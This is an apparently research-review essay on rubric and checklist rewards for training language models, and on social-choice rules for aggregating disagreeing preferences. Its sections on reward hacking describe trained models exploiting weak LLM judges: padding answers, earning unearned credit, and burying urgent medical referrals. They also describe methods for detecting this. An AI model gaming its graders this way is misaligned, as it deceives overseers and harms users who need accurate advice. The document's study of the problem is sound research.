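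Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared strong LLM judges with medical and science experts on yes-or-no criteria. The judges scored about 80 out of 100 on macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that counts "met" and "not met" equally. The researchers say experts agree with each other to a similar degree, so even experts often disagree about a single criterion. People would probably agree more about whether an answer mentions an ambulance than about whether it explains the danger clearly.

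### Gains from rubrics and checklists

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, tested whether rubrics could be used to train models, and not just to evaluate them. For about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science prompts, they had stronger models write a rubric from each prompt's reference answer. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that generates several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. GPT-4o-mini scored the answers against the rubrics.

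In the weighted-sum version, an essential criterion was worth 1.0, an important one 0.7, an optional one 0.3 and avoiding a common mistake 0.9. A second version, which gave GPT-4o-mini the whole rubric and asked for one rating from 1 to 10, did best overall. It beat training on an overall rating without a rubric by up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations with criteria written by physicians, and by up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. A fixed list of generic criteria, such as conciseness and correctness, did poorly because it missed what each prompt required.

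A smaller experiment with 3,500 training prompts from HealthBench helps explain the gains. In the last three rows, the judge saw the rubric and gave one overall rating.

| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Overall rating | 23.9% |
| Overall rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written with a reference answer | 35.9% |
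| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |

Giving the judge a reference answer provided 7.8 of the 12 points between the first row and the best result. A rubric written without that answer did about equally well. Even the weakest rubric method surpassed the reference-based rating, but only by 0.3 points, a difference Gunjal and colleagues call significant. The rubric and the reference answer seem to provide much of the same information, though using both seems to help somewhat more.

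In the main experiment, GPT-4o-mini also judged the HealthBench results, so some of the 31% gain may come from learning to score well with that judge. The gain on GPQA-Diamond is harder to explain this way, since its questions have known answers. The weights made little difference. Removing the importance labels raised the HealthBench score from 37.2% to 38.8%, while keeping only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9%.

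*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) applied a similar idea to ordinary chatbot requests. The researchers generated checklists for 130,000 real user instructions by having a model describe how several sample answers could fail. Qwen2.5-72B scored each answer on each item from 0 to 100, and a short program also checked items such as a required keyword. The researchers used the weighted average of the item scores to pick the better answer in each pair, then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on these pairs with direct preference optimisation.

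They compared this with other ways of picking the better answer. Two were existing reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM. Skywork gives one overall score, while ArmoRM combines several scores. Two others used the same 72-billion-parameter judge without a checklist. The first two columns show the share of stated requirements that the trained model met, and the last two show how often it beat GPT-4 models on general requests.

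| Source of preferences | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 78.1% | 82.6% | 51.3% | 33.5% |
| Skywork reward model | 82.0% | 79.4% | 55.1% | 44.8% |
| ArmoRM reward model | 83.5% | 81.2% | 50.8% | 37.6% |
| Judge, average of four fixed aspects | 80.0% | 80.8% | 52.8% | 33.7% |
| Judge, one overall score | 76.1% | 81.5% | 51.0% | 28.8% |
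| Judge, checklist for each prompt | 84.1% | 84.4% | 54.6% | 36.2% |

Among the three methods that used the same judge, the checklist did best on every benchmark, which is good evidence that specific criteria helped. But the paper's title is too strong, because Skywork did better than the checklist on both tests of general requests, by a wide margin on AlpacaEval, and the tests where checklists won are built from lists of requirements.

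The checklists were also worse than both reward models at picking the preferred answer on RewardBench, particularly on safety, where they scored 71.4% and Skywork scored 93.0%. A method can therefore be a good source of training preferences without being the most accurate judge. Scoring the answers also took a lot of compute, about four days on eight high-end processors, mostly because the judge scored every item 25 times. Using five scores per item cut the time by more than half and kept much of the benefit.

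### Treating criteria like exam questions

A weighted sum gives the same reward to any two answers with the same total, even if one met only easy criteria and the other met a hard one. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, borrow a method from educational testing to tell them apart. Each criterion has a difficulty $b_k$ and a discrimination $a_k$, which is how sharply it separates good answers from bad ones. An answer of quality $z$ meets the criterion with probability

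$$P(c_k = 1 \mid z) = \Phi\big(a_k(z - b_k)\big),$$

where $\Phi$ is again the cumulative normal distribution. A small network predicts $a_k$ and $b_k$ from the prompt and the criterion's wording. The reward is the value of $z$ that best explains all the verdicts together, assuming that quality follows a normal distribution.

For example, three criteria might have difficulties of −1, 0 and 1, each with a discrimination of 1. If quality has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, an answer that meets only the easiest criterion gets a reward of about −0.34, and one that meets only the hardest gets about −0.25. An equally weighted sum would give both answers the same reward.

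The researchers trained Qwen3.5-4B on four sets of prompts with rubrics and measured the share of criteria that its answers met. The average was 71.0% before training, 73.4% after training on the weighted sum and 75.1% with the new method, 1.7 points above the sum. The gains were larger on difficult medical and science criteria, at 2.8 to 5.6 points. But with two other models the new method scored within 0.2 points of the weighted sum, and each condition had only one training run, so the benefit may depend on the model or be partly luck.

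Reducing the amount of judging may be more useful. Between 52% and 81% of criteria got the same verdict for every answer in a group, so they didn't affect how a weighted sum ranked the answers. The method can pick the criteria likely to be most informative and skip the rest. With half the criteria judged, it scored within 0.1 points of the weighted sum with all of them, whereas picking half at random lowered the weighted sum's score by 2.3 points. The method also shortened each training step on the medical and science prompts by 24% to 29%.

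The method assumes that all the criteria reflect a single underlying quality. This is reasonable for a set of facts that a good medical answer should contain, but not for criteria that conflict, such as brevity and detail. A criterion's effect on the reward also depends on how well it separates good answers from bad ones, which may not match its importance. If good and bad answers were about equally likely to mention the ambulance, that criterion would have little effect on the reward, however many points a physician had given it. Yazdani and colleagues also found that the verdicts on similarly worded criteria were more closely related than their model allowed for, so overlapping criteria could still count for too much.

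### When easy criteria make up for a critical one

The chest pain example showed that an answer can lose points for a serious omission and regain them elsewhere. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found that models learn to do this. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics with a weighted sum, then gave its HealthBench answers two scores. The "coverage" score used the detailed criteria for each conversation, which resemble the ones used in training. The "appropriateness" score used a separate set of criteria that physicians had agreed on, and measured whether the answer gets the main decision right for the user.

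Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters in reply to a message that said only "My baby has a fever". The reply failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was that it should not bury the referral to a doctor in a long text.

The researchers say this happens because some points take less effort to earn than others. A correct decision about urgency and a reminder to drink water may earn the same reward, but the model can already write the reminder. They checked this by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9 points, a change no larger than rewording an answer caused.

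They then trained models with different rewards to find out what would prevent the fall:

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, half the maximum length | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum with different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Same criteria in all-or-nothing groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
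| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Shorter answers and different weights barely helped. Grouping the same criteria, and giving credit only when an answer met every criterion in a group, recovered about a third of the loss. The full method also rewrites each group as one description and adds a clause that cancels the group's credit for a specified failure, such as delaying urgent care. Asking for one overall score with the checklist in view did about as well in medicine but much worse on science questions. Appropriateness was still far below the untrained model's in every case, partly because points from one group could still make up for points missed in another.

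Groups alone would not fix the chest pain example. If the ambulance and the causes formed one group worth 8 points, and the two kinds of advice about rest formed another worth 4, A would get 0 out of 12 and B would get 4. Putting everything in one group would give both answers zero, so the model would have nothing to learn from comparing them. When the researchers tried a single group, about two thirds of the sets of answers received identical rewards.

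Making other criteria depend on the critical one protects it more directly. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) builds a graph of such dependencies for each rubric and uses it to adjust the scores. The advice to rest could then earn points only if the answer had mentioned the ambulance. However, the developer has to specify the dependencies correctly, and a wrong one could remove deserved credit.

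The weighted sum was harmful on some tasks but not on writing, where judges who saw no rubric nearly always preferred the trained model to the untrained one. The researchers can't fully explain this, but suggest that the model may have worked the extra material into the text instead of adding it at the end.

### Credit for content that is missing

Verdicts can also be wrong before they are combined, because judges credit answers for things they don't contain. In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) give the example of a patient who asks how often to have check-ups after a stent procedure and whether this varies by region. The rubric required the answer to ask where the patient lived. The answer only noted that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge marked the criterion as met.

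To find out how common this is, they took 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a criterion during training and had GPT-5.5 remove everything needed to meet that criterion but keep the general statements. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit 82.0% of the time, and GPT-5.4-mini 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 removed the general statements instead, GPT-4o-mini gave credit 93.1% of the time and GPT-5.4-mini 95.0%. GPT-4o-mini's verdict therefore depended only slightly on whether the answer contained the required content. The 82.0% and 69.8% figures would be somewhat too high if GPT-5.5 sometimes left part of that content in place.

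Undeserved credit matters in training because GRPO compares answers with one another. If one answer asks where the patient lives and another gets the same credit without asking, training doesn't teach the model to ask. Fan and Yoon trained Qwen3-8B on HealthBench rubrics and had three stronger models score its answers to other prompts. The training reward rose while those scores fell.

Their solution uses the lowest of three scores that the judge gives for each criterion: whether the answer satisfies it, whether the required content is present, and whether evidence supports it. The method also revises unclear criteria and gives more weight to the kinds of criteria the model keeps failing. Compared with ordinary GRPO, it raised accuracy on PubMedQA, a test of medical questions about research abstracts, by 6.0 to 20.4 points.

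Much of that gain may not require a better rubric. For Qwen3-8B, ordinary GRPO scored 70.0% and the new method 76.8%, but Dr. GRPO, a different version of the training algorithm, scored 76.4%. Each configuration had only one training run, so the 0.4-point difference between the last two means little. Removing the evidence checks from the new method lowered scores by 1.2 points on difficult HealthBench questions and 2.6 on a dental imaging test, so the checks seem to help modestly.

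### How gaming shows itself

A rising training reward can mean that a model is improving or that it is exploiting its judge. To tell which, Mahmoud and colleagues tracked the criteria a model had just begun to earn credit for and had three stronger judges check them. When GPT-4o-mini was the training judge, all three rejected 39% of the new credits early in medical training and 65% later. In science, the share rose from 63% to 75%. With a stronger training judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the share was between 15% and 28% and did not rise. Bigger models exploited GPT-4o-mini about as much as smaller ones did.

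In 36% of the cases where the judge wrongly gave credit, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them. In 35%, the judge assumed something the answer never stated. In the remaining 29%, the answer covered a related point or only the general topic. Splitting compound criteria could prevent some of these mistakes, but it creates more criteria to weight and more chances for overlap.

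Even with a stronger judge, a model can still exploit what the rubric leaves out. After a model's medical training with the stronger judge, judges that saw the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, but the same judges preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't see the rubric. On 7-point scales, the trained model's answers were 1.1 points more complete but 2.9 points less concise, 1.1 less relevant and 0.9 less factually correct.

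Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the rubrics cause the problem, because about 90% of the weight was for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and under 9% was for being correct or avoiding a fault. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* instead attributes the same pattern to adding up the points, since regrouping the criteria recovered a third of the loss without any new penalties. Both explanations are probably partly right, since adding failure clauses for faults that no criterion mentioned brought a small further gain.

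Gaming can also be visible in the answers. In early experiments with checklists, models sometimes wrote an overview of the answer instead of the answer itself. In response, the researchers added a maximum-weight requirement to every checklist that the answer address the request directly, without unnecessary material, and in a suitable tone.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) recommends having a stronger judge from a different model family score the answers every 20 training steps. A developer can then track how far the training judge overrates the model, and how often the stronger judge rejects criteria that the training judge credited. If three frontier models are too expensive to run that often, Mahmoud and colleagues offer a cheaper signal. They show the model the rubric while it writes answers, then measure how much less likely it would have been to write the same answers without the rubric. This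 gap shrinks as the model learns what the rubric requires. When the gap stopped shrinking, the stronger judges' scores had usually stopped improving too, while GPT-4o-mini's reward kept rising.

These warning signs are hard to test with real judges because nobody knows exactly when exploitation begins. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately give a judge known biases, so they can see when a model starts to exploit them and whether a detector flags this.

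A remedy can also appear to work because it slows training. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a stronger penalty for drifting from the original model restored appropriateness, but only because the model had almost stopped learning. To rule this out, *Rubric Dropout*, which randomly leaves out criteria during training, also checks that the ordinary reward still rises.

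## Combining the preferences of people who disagree

Weighing criteria is hard even when everyone accepts the same rubric. When users want different things, a developer also has to weigh one person's gain against another's loss, and training still requires a single score for each answer. An ordinary reward model produces that score by a rule its developer probably never chose.

### The voting rule inside a reward model

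Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with enough data, a standard reward model ranks answers by Borda count. An answer's Borda count is the share of comparisons it would win against random alternatives, with random annotators judging in random hidden contexts.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. The Bradley-Terry penalty is at its lowest when the win rate that the scores predict for each answer equals its actual win rate:

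$$\mathrm{Borda}(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y'}\big[\sigma(r(y) - r(y'))\big],$$

where $y'$ is a random alternative. Raising $r(y)$ always raises the right-hand side, so an answer with a higher Borda count must have a higher score. The identity is much older than language models. Ernst Zermelo published it in 1929, in a paper on tournament results.

Borda count favors answers that many people find acceptable over answers that some people love. Shirali and colleagues illustrate this with three equally common types of user who want summaries of different lengths. The Borda counts below follow from their numbers.

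| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility for users who like long summaries | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Utility for users who like short summaries | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Utility for users who slightly prefer medium | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average utility | 1.33 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| Borda count | 49.8% | 50.3% | 49.8% |

The medium summary wins by a tiny margin, although it has the lowest average utility and nobody likes it much. Strong optimisation against the reward can turn even a small difference in scores into a large change in what the chatbot writes.

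The winner also depends on which answers the annotators happened to compare. In another of Shirali and colleagues' examples, raising a third answer's share of the comparisons from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two, although nobody's preferences have changed. Across 1,519 questions from Pew opinion surveys, they found that changing how often each option was compared could change the Borda ranking for 306 questions and the top option for 136. They had to estimate each group's preferences from how often it chose each option, and the surveys didn't involve chatbot answers, so the effect may be more or less common in preference data.

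Near-copies cause a similar problem, because an answer that beats five paraphrases of a weak rival gets credit five times. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours, but it requires a definition of "close".

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Borda count gives the same ranking as expected utility, the average utility across contexts, if hidden context adds random variation from the same distribution to each answer's utility, independently for each answer. Slips of attention might meet this condition, but differences in what people need usually don't, because they affect some answers far more than others. Borda count can rank answers differently from expected utility even when the majority prefers the answer with the higher expected utility in every pair.

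The difference arises because Borda count uses only an answer's rank within each context. An answer that a user prefers to 90% of the alternatives gets 0.9 from that user, whether it is slightly better or much better. This limits the influence of people with extreme preferences, which can be good or bad. Borda count also gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. Someone who wants answer A to win can help it by voting against its main rival, even when comparing the rival with answers they like less. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) mentions a training method, Median-of-MLEs, that is designed to make such manipulation mostly pointless.

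Real reward models only approximate Borda count. The theorem assumes that each answer can have its own score, but a real model calculates scores from shared features, so fitting one comparison better can mean fitting another worse. Halpern and colleagues cite a proof that a model with linear features can score an answer below one that every annotator considered worse. Many developers also reduce several labels to a majority verdict before training. The model then ranks answers by how many others they beat by majority vote, which is a different voting rule that ignores the size of each majority.

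### A minority with more at stake

Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that helps high school students apply to college. Most of its customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. The company trains the chatbot on its customers' preferences, and the chatbot learns to leave the grants out.

Suppose reading about the grants takes 1 point from each of 80% of users and gives 20 points to each of the other 20%. If everyone picks the answer that is better for them, the answer that mentions the grants loses 80% of its comparisons. If choices are instead random and follow the Bradley-Terry model, it still loses 58%. But if everyone were shown the information about the grants, users would gain an average of $0.2 \times 20 - 0.8 \times 1 = 3.2$ points.

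More comparisons would not reveal the mistake. If the information were worth only 2 points to low-income students, showing it to everyone would lose 0.4 points on average, so leaving it out would be right. Yet users who always pick the better answer for themselves would make the same choices in both cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that even unlimited comparisons cannot always recover the ranking by expected utility.

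If the chatbot can identify who needs aid, it can show the information only to them, for an average gain of $0.2 \times 20 = 4.0$. Of this 4.0-point improvement over the ordinary reward model, 3.2 points come from learning how much the information matters to the people who need it, and 0.8 from identifying which user is asking.

That 0.8 is easy to lose. If the chatbot guesses each user's need correctly with probability $a$, the average gain is

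$$0.2 \times 20a - 0.8 \times (1-a) = 4.8a - 0.8.$$

At 90% accuracy this is 3.52, still better than showing the information to everyone, but at 80% it is 3.04, which is worse. The two approaches are equally good at about 83%, so a developer whose guesses are less accurate than this would do better to show the information to all users.

The kind of mistake also matters. The chatbot loses 20 points if it fails to tell a low-income student about grants and 1 point if it tells anyone else, so it should include the information whenever the chance that the user needs it is above 1 in 21. Suppose a cautious version reaches 98% of low-income students but also shows the information to 40% of other users. It gains 3.60 points on average, more than the version with 90% accuracy, although it is right about only 68% of users. A team should therefore judge its context inference by how much it benefits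 users compared with the best single answer it could give everyone without context.

### How much average utility comparisons can lose

Gölz and colleagues measure the general size of this problem with a ratio they call distortion. In the worst case over possible populations, it is the best average utility any single policy could achieve, divided by the trained chatbot's average utility. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means users could be getting half the average utility that was possible.

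The bounds depend on $\beta$, which measures how reliably people choose the answer they value more. Utilities run from 0 to 1, and a user with a $\beta$ of about 4.6 picks an answer worth 1 over an answer worth 0 in 99% of comparisons. Larger values of $\beta$ make the problem worse, because nearly deterministic choices contain little information about strength of preference. The middle column is for a chatbot that can change freely in training, and the last column is for the usual case, in which it has to stay close to the starting model.

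| Method | Free to change | Kept close to the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | At least about $\beta$, at most of order $\beta^2$ | Can grow exponentially with $\beta$ |
| Nash learning | About $\beta/2$ | About $\beta/2$ |
| Any method, one comparison per user | At least about $\beta/2$ | At least about $\beta/2$ |

Nash learning from human feedback looks for a mix of answers that no other mix would beat on average in direct comparisons, without using scores. With a $\beta$ of 4.6, its distortion is at most 2.34, while the bound for RLHF without the restriction is the square of that, about 5.5.

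Populations like the college applicants set the limit on all methods. Suppose 2.3% of users value one special answer at 1 and everything else at 0. The other 97.7% value the special answer at 0 and everything else at 0.01. With a $\beta$ of 4.6, votes split evenly between any two answers, so no method can identify the special one. The special answer has an average utility of 0.023, compared with 0.0098 for each of the others, a ratio of about 2.34.

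RLHF's exponential loss has a different cause, as a small example shows. Suppose 4% of users value answer B at 1 and answers A and C at 0. The other 96% value C at 1, A at 0.22 and B at 0. B then beats C in 4.9% of comparisons, and A beats C in 4.6%. If nearly all the comparisons involve C, the reward model scores B above A. This ranking does no harm if the chatbot can learn to write C. But if the starting model almost never writes C, and the penalty for drifting from that model keeps C rare, the chatbot has to choose between A and B, and it picks B, with an average utility of 0.04, over A, with 0.21.

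In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (2026), Oko, Ulichney and colleagues replied that this failure comes from the mismatch in the data, not from RLHF itself. In the example, C is common in the comparisons but rare in the chatbot's own answers. The researchers analyse a version of RLHF that limits how extreme the rewards can be. In a representative case, they find that distortion grows roughly as $\beta B$, where $B$ is a limit on the logarithm of that mismatch. If the compared answers come from the starting model, distortion is at most proportional to $\beta$, which is the best possible apart from a constant factor. The paper's lay summary calls the loss "relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme".

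The reply is a good reason not to abandon RLHF just because users disagree. It also suggests a team should have people compare its own model's answers instead of reusing comparisons of other models' answers. But RLHF's guarantee is "decent" relative to the limit that anonymous comparisons place on every method, and the constant factor could lower it further. Neither paper measures how close real users come to these worst cases.

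### How much to record about annotators

A team can recover some of the missing information by recording who made each choice. Shirali and colleagues, who proved that anonymous choices cannot reveal average rewards, also work out what is possible with different amounts of information about annotators.

Knowing which pairs of labels came from the same person is the smallest useful step. Two labels per person, unlike one, can show whether an even split like the one over the pizza essays means that people are indifferent or divided, and how much they disagree.

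Shirali and colleagues use this to correct direct preference optimisation. If $d$ is how much more a user values A than B, and $\bar d$ is its average over users, the share who pick A is approximately

$$P(A \succ B) \approx \sigma(\bar d) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma''(\bar d)\,\mathrm{Var}(d).$$

Ordinary training uses only the first term. When A is better on average, $\sigma''$ is negative, so disagreement pulls the vote towards an even split and makes A's lead look too small. The correction estimates the variance with a second model, which learns to jointly predict two choices by the same person. Nobody has to judge the same pair twice, but the result is still an approximation. In a small simulation, the correction moved the trained model closer to the best policy, and a stronger correction than the theory recommends worked better.

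With much more information, the approximation becomes unnecessary. Suppose that beginners and experts are equally common, that a typical beginner prefers A by 2 points, and that a typical expert prefers B by 3. If one beginner and one expert each compare the answers, both pick A 4.2% of the time and both pick B 11.4% of the time. The natural logarithm of the ratio of the first percentage to the second is −1, which is the sum of the two preferences (2 − 3). We can therefore use the cases where the two people agree to determine which answer has the higher average reward.

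However, the two agree on only 16% of comparisons, and the method discards the rest. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types of user, any loss function that trains the chatbot directly and reliably finds the best policy has to ignore every comparison on which the types disagree. The alternative described earlier, training a separate reward model for each type and averaging them, avoids discarding these comparisons.

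The researchers tested the agreement method on chatbot data with three simulated types of annotator, who preferred long, short or medium-length text. The reward model's rankings matched the true average reward in 93.9% of cases, up from 89.6% with anonymous labels. But the comparison doesn't count the labels discarded when the researchers resampled the three types' choices for each pair until all three agreed. With real annotators, the cost of collecting those extra labels could easily outweigh a gain of 4 points. Storing an anonymous identifier with each label costs almost nothing and seems the better place to start.

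### Choosing a rule explicitly

Once a team knows the preferences in each context separately, it can decide how to combine them. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* treats several such rules, including maximising average utility and limiting harm, as different ways of choosing from the same set of possible effects on users. The choice between them is therefore largely about values. These are four options, with what each would do about the aid information:

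| Rule | What it needs to know | Decision about aid information | Whom it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | Strength of preference on a common scale, and how common each context is | Show it to everyone | People whose losses others' gains outweigh |
| Chosen jury | Labels linked to annotators' backgrounds, and who should have a seat | Show it if low-income jurors have a majority | Groups with few seats or few annotators |
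| Worst-off group | How well off each group is, on a common scale | Depends on how well off each group already is | Large groups that lose a lot so that a small one gains a little |
| Each user's context | The context of the person asking | Show it to low-income students | Users whose context it gets wrong |

**Expected utility** is the natural choice if a point is worth the same to everyone, but preference data rarely shows that it is. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a student who values the aid information at 5 points picks it 99.3% of the time, and one who values it at 20 points almost always picks it. Comparisons can barely distinguish the two, so a team would have to estimate the stakes from something else, such as the value of the grants. Expected utility also ignores how gains are distributed. In an example from Halpern and colleagues, one answer gives everyone 2 points, and another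 gives half of the users 3 and the rest 1. Both have the same expected utility, though many people would consider the first fairer.

**A chosen jury** gives each group weight according to its share of the seats. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) introduced this method to decide whether online comments are toxic. A developer specifies the jury, such as six men and six women, with a quarter of the seats for Black jurors. A model trained on individual annotators' labels predicts how each juror would rate a new comment. The system draws many juries that fit the description and reports the median jury's verdict, along with how often other juries would have decided differently. The developer can also vary the jury by subject, for example by including more women for comments on an article about women's rights.

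The training data contained 107,620 comments, each labelled by five of 17,280 annotators, who also gave details such as their gender, race, age and politics. When 18 moderators of online communities designed their own juries, non-White people had 2.9 times as much representation on those juries as in the dataset. The juries changed 14% of the verdicts. On a scale from 0 to 4, the model's predictions of individual jurors' ratings were off by 0.62 on average, compared with 1.05 for a standard model that predicts one rating for everyone.

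An error of 0.62 is still large when the cutoff between toxic and non-toxic is 1, although averaging over jurors reduces it. Jurors' predicted votes also count equally, however much each juror has at stake. Low-income students are 20% of users, but they would need seven of the 12 jury seats to get the aid information shown. Somebody has to decide to give them those seats, and Gordon and colleagues argue that the developer is responsible for that decision.

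In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) aim to **protect the worst-off group**. Their method groups annotators by assigning each person to the reward model that best predicts their choices, then retrains each model on its group. During chatbot training, it repeatedly finds the group with the lowest expected reward and improves the answers for that group.

They first showed that a single reward model can serve a minority badly. With two equally large groups of simulated users, the model correctly predicted one group's choices 70.4% of the time. When the other group was ten times as large, this accuracy fell to 42%, worse than guessing, while accuracy for the larger group was 71.6%. They then compared chatbots trained with the two approaches on three pairs of groups with conflicting tastes, using GPT-4 to judge how often each chatbot's answers were better than the original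 model's.

| Pair of groups | Single reward, larger group | Single reward, smaller group | Max-min, first group | Max-min, second group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.1% | 45.1% | 57.5% | 60.0% |
| 2 | 54.0% | 46.0% | 54.5% | 56.0% |
| 3 | 56.0% | 45.0% | 57.8% | 55.6% |

The smaller group gained 10 to 15 points, and the larger group lost nothing. This is encouraging, but the test had only 50 prompts, and GPT-4 simulated the users. When the groups were equal in size, a single reward model had win rates of 52% to 56%, so giving the minority more weight in the training data would have provided much of the benefit.

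The method also requires knowing which group is worst off, and comparisons do not reveal that. In the college example, suppose everyone's utility is zero if the chatbot leaves out the aid information. Including it lowers high-income students to −1, so a rule that protects the worst-off group would leave it out. Now suppose instead that low-income students start at −30 because they cannot afford college. Including the information raises them to −10. They are the worst-off group either way, so the rule would include it. Every comparison is the same in both cases. This illustrates Shirali and colleagues' result that only weighted sums give a ranking that comparisons can determine. A team that wants to protect the worst-off group needs outside evidence about which group that is.

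**Using each user's context** avoids many of these trade-offs. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) considers a population in which half the users value only answer A and half value only answer B. Any single policy has an average utility of 0.5, while a policy that is given each user's type can average 1. The distortion bounds for a single policy therefore do not limit what a chatbot can achieve with context.

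A user usually belongs to several groups, such as low-income students and students applying to study medicine, and each group may want something different. Training separately for every combination would divide the data too finely, since 20 groups can produce about a million combinations. Brodkey and colleagues instead keep one mix of answers for each group, blend the mixes for the groups a user belongs to, and update them after that user makes a single comparison. They prove that every group eventually gets the same guarantee that Nash learning gives the whole population. The data needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but small groups need more.

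Their results also show that context does not improve the worst-case guarantee if the recorded groups have nothing to do with what people want. If nearly everyone in a group has the same favourite answer, distortion for that group approaches 1. In a test with people's ratings of four coffees and one simulated comparison per person, the worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 under ordinary Nash learning. Choosing among four coffees is much simpler than answering open-ended questions, and the system had error-free information about each person's groups, which the college chatbot would not have.

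### When one answer has to serve everyone

Some decisions cannot vary by user. A moderator either removes a comment or leaves it up for all its readers, and a chatbot in a group conversation writes one reply that everybody sees. Knowing each person's context helps explain the disagreement, but someone still has to decide whose preference to follow. More facts about the situation will not resolve a conflict over what Sen called basic judgments.

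The same is true when an answer affects people other than the user. Someone who asks for help making a weapon may sincerely prefer a full answer, and a perfect profile would predict that. But the user's context is the wrong basis for the decision, because the people at risk are not part of the conversation. Shirali and colleagues suggest that a single policy may be better where a shared standard of truth or safety matters more than individual preferences. Halpern and colleagues add that personalisation can narrow the information people see and reinforce what they already believe.

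Halpern and colleagues list several ways to preserve disagreement instead of resolving it. A chatbot can present several answers side by side, write a statement that different groups would accept, or choose at random among policies that represent different groups. These methods suit questions such as how to summarise a political debate, but they are less useful when the chatbot has to act. For example, if 70% of people wanted a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests, one that refused them at random 70% of the time would satisfy almost nobody.

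Removing conflicting criteria from the data doesn't resolve the disagreement either. CoVal-core kept only criteria that one answer could satisfy together, which makes the scores easier to use but leaves out people whose criteria didn't fit. In such cases, the developer has to choose a rule for combining preferences, and context can show who would lose under it. In a scenario from Gordon and colleagues, the founder of a social network invites members to try out different juries, see which decisions change, and agree on one jury before the system affects anyone's posts.

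## Testing whether added context is worth its cost

In the experiments described so far, human-written context raised some judges' accuracy by more than 25 points, while guessed context sometimes lowered it. A team can't predict from these results how context would affect accuracy with its own users and judge, but it can find out by running a test on a few hundred labelled comparisons, which costs far less than collecting context for a whole dataset.

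### One judge, five kinds of context

The test uses pairs of answers for which the team already knows which one the user preferred. The same judge predicts each preference five times, with:

1. no context, only the prompt and the answers
2. context that a model generates from what a deployed system would know, usually just the prompt
3. context that a person writes, preferably the user, before seeing the answers
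4. context borrowed from a different prompt, chosen at random
5. hindsight context, which a model writes after seeing which answer the user preferred

The judge's model, instructions and answer order have to stay the same throughout the test. The instructions should also be good from the start. On RubricBench, GPT-4o-mini's own rubrics seemed to help it, but the apparent benefit disappeared when other researchers improved the judge's prompt.

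| Comparison | What the difference measures | Result that should stop the project |
|---|---|---|
| Hindsight and none | Whether the judge can use context at all | Little or no gain |
| Human-written and none | How much accurate context adds | Little or no gain |
| Human-written and borrowed | Whether the content matters, or just having more instructions | No difference |
| Generated and none | What users would gain from the system as built | No gain, unless users can supply the context themselves |
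| Human-written and generated | How much accuracy the system loses by guessing | None, but a large gap means the team should work on inference |

Hindsight context can reveal which answer was preferred, so a high score with it proves little. A low score is more informative because it means the judge ignores context or the recorded choices are too erratic to predict. In the Chatbot Arena experiments by Pitis and colleagues, hindsight context raised GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy from 72.0% to 85.8%. Generated context provided 37% of this gain, compared with only 7% for their context-aware reward model. This may be because GPT-4 Turbo scored each answer separately, while the model that generated the context was given both answers. The team should therefore give the generator only information that the judge also has.

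Testing guidance borrowed from another area is easy to leave out, but it can change the conclusion. When Yue and colleagues tried their reusable guidance on areas it was not written for, it sometimes lowered accuracy, so the content clearly mattered. But on one set of mathematics questions, guidance from a general reasoning area raised accuracy by 32% relative to no guidance, while guidance written for those questions raised it by only 17%. A team that tested only the guidance written for those questions would have attributed the gain to its specific content, even though more general advice could provide the same gain.

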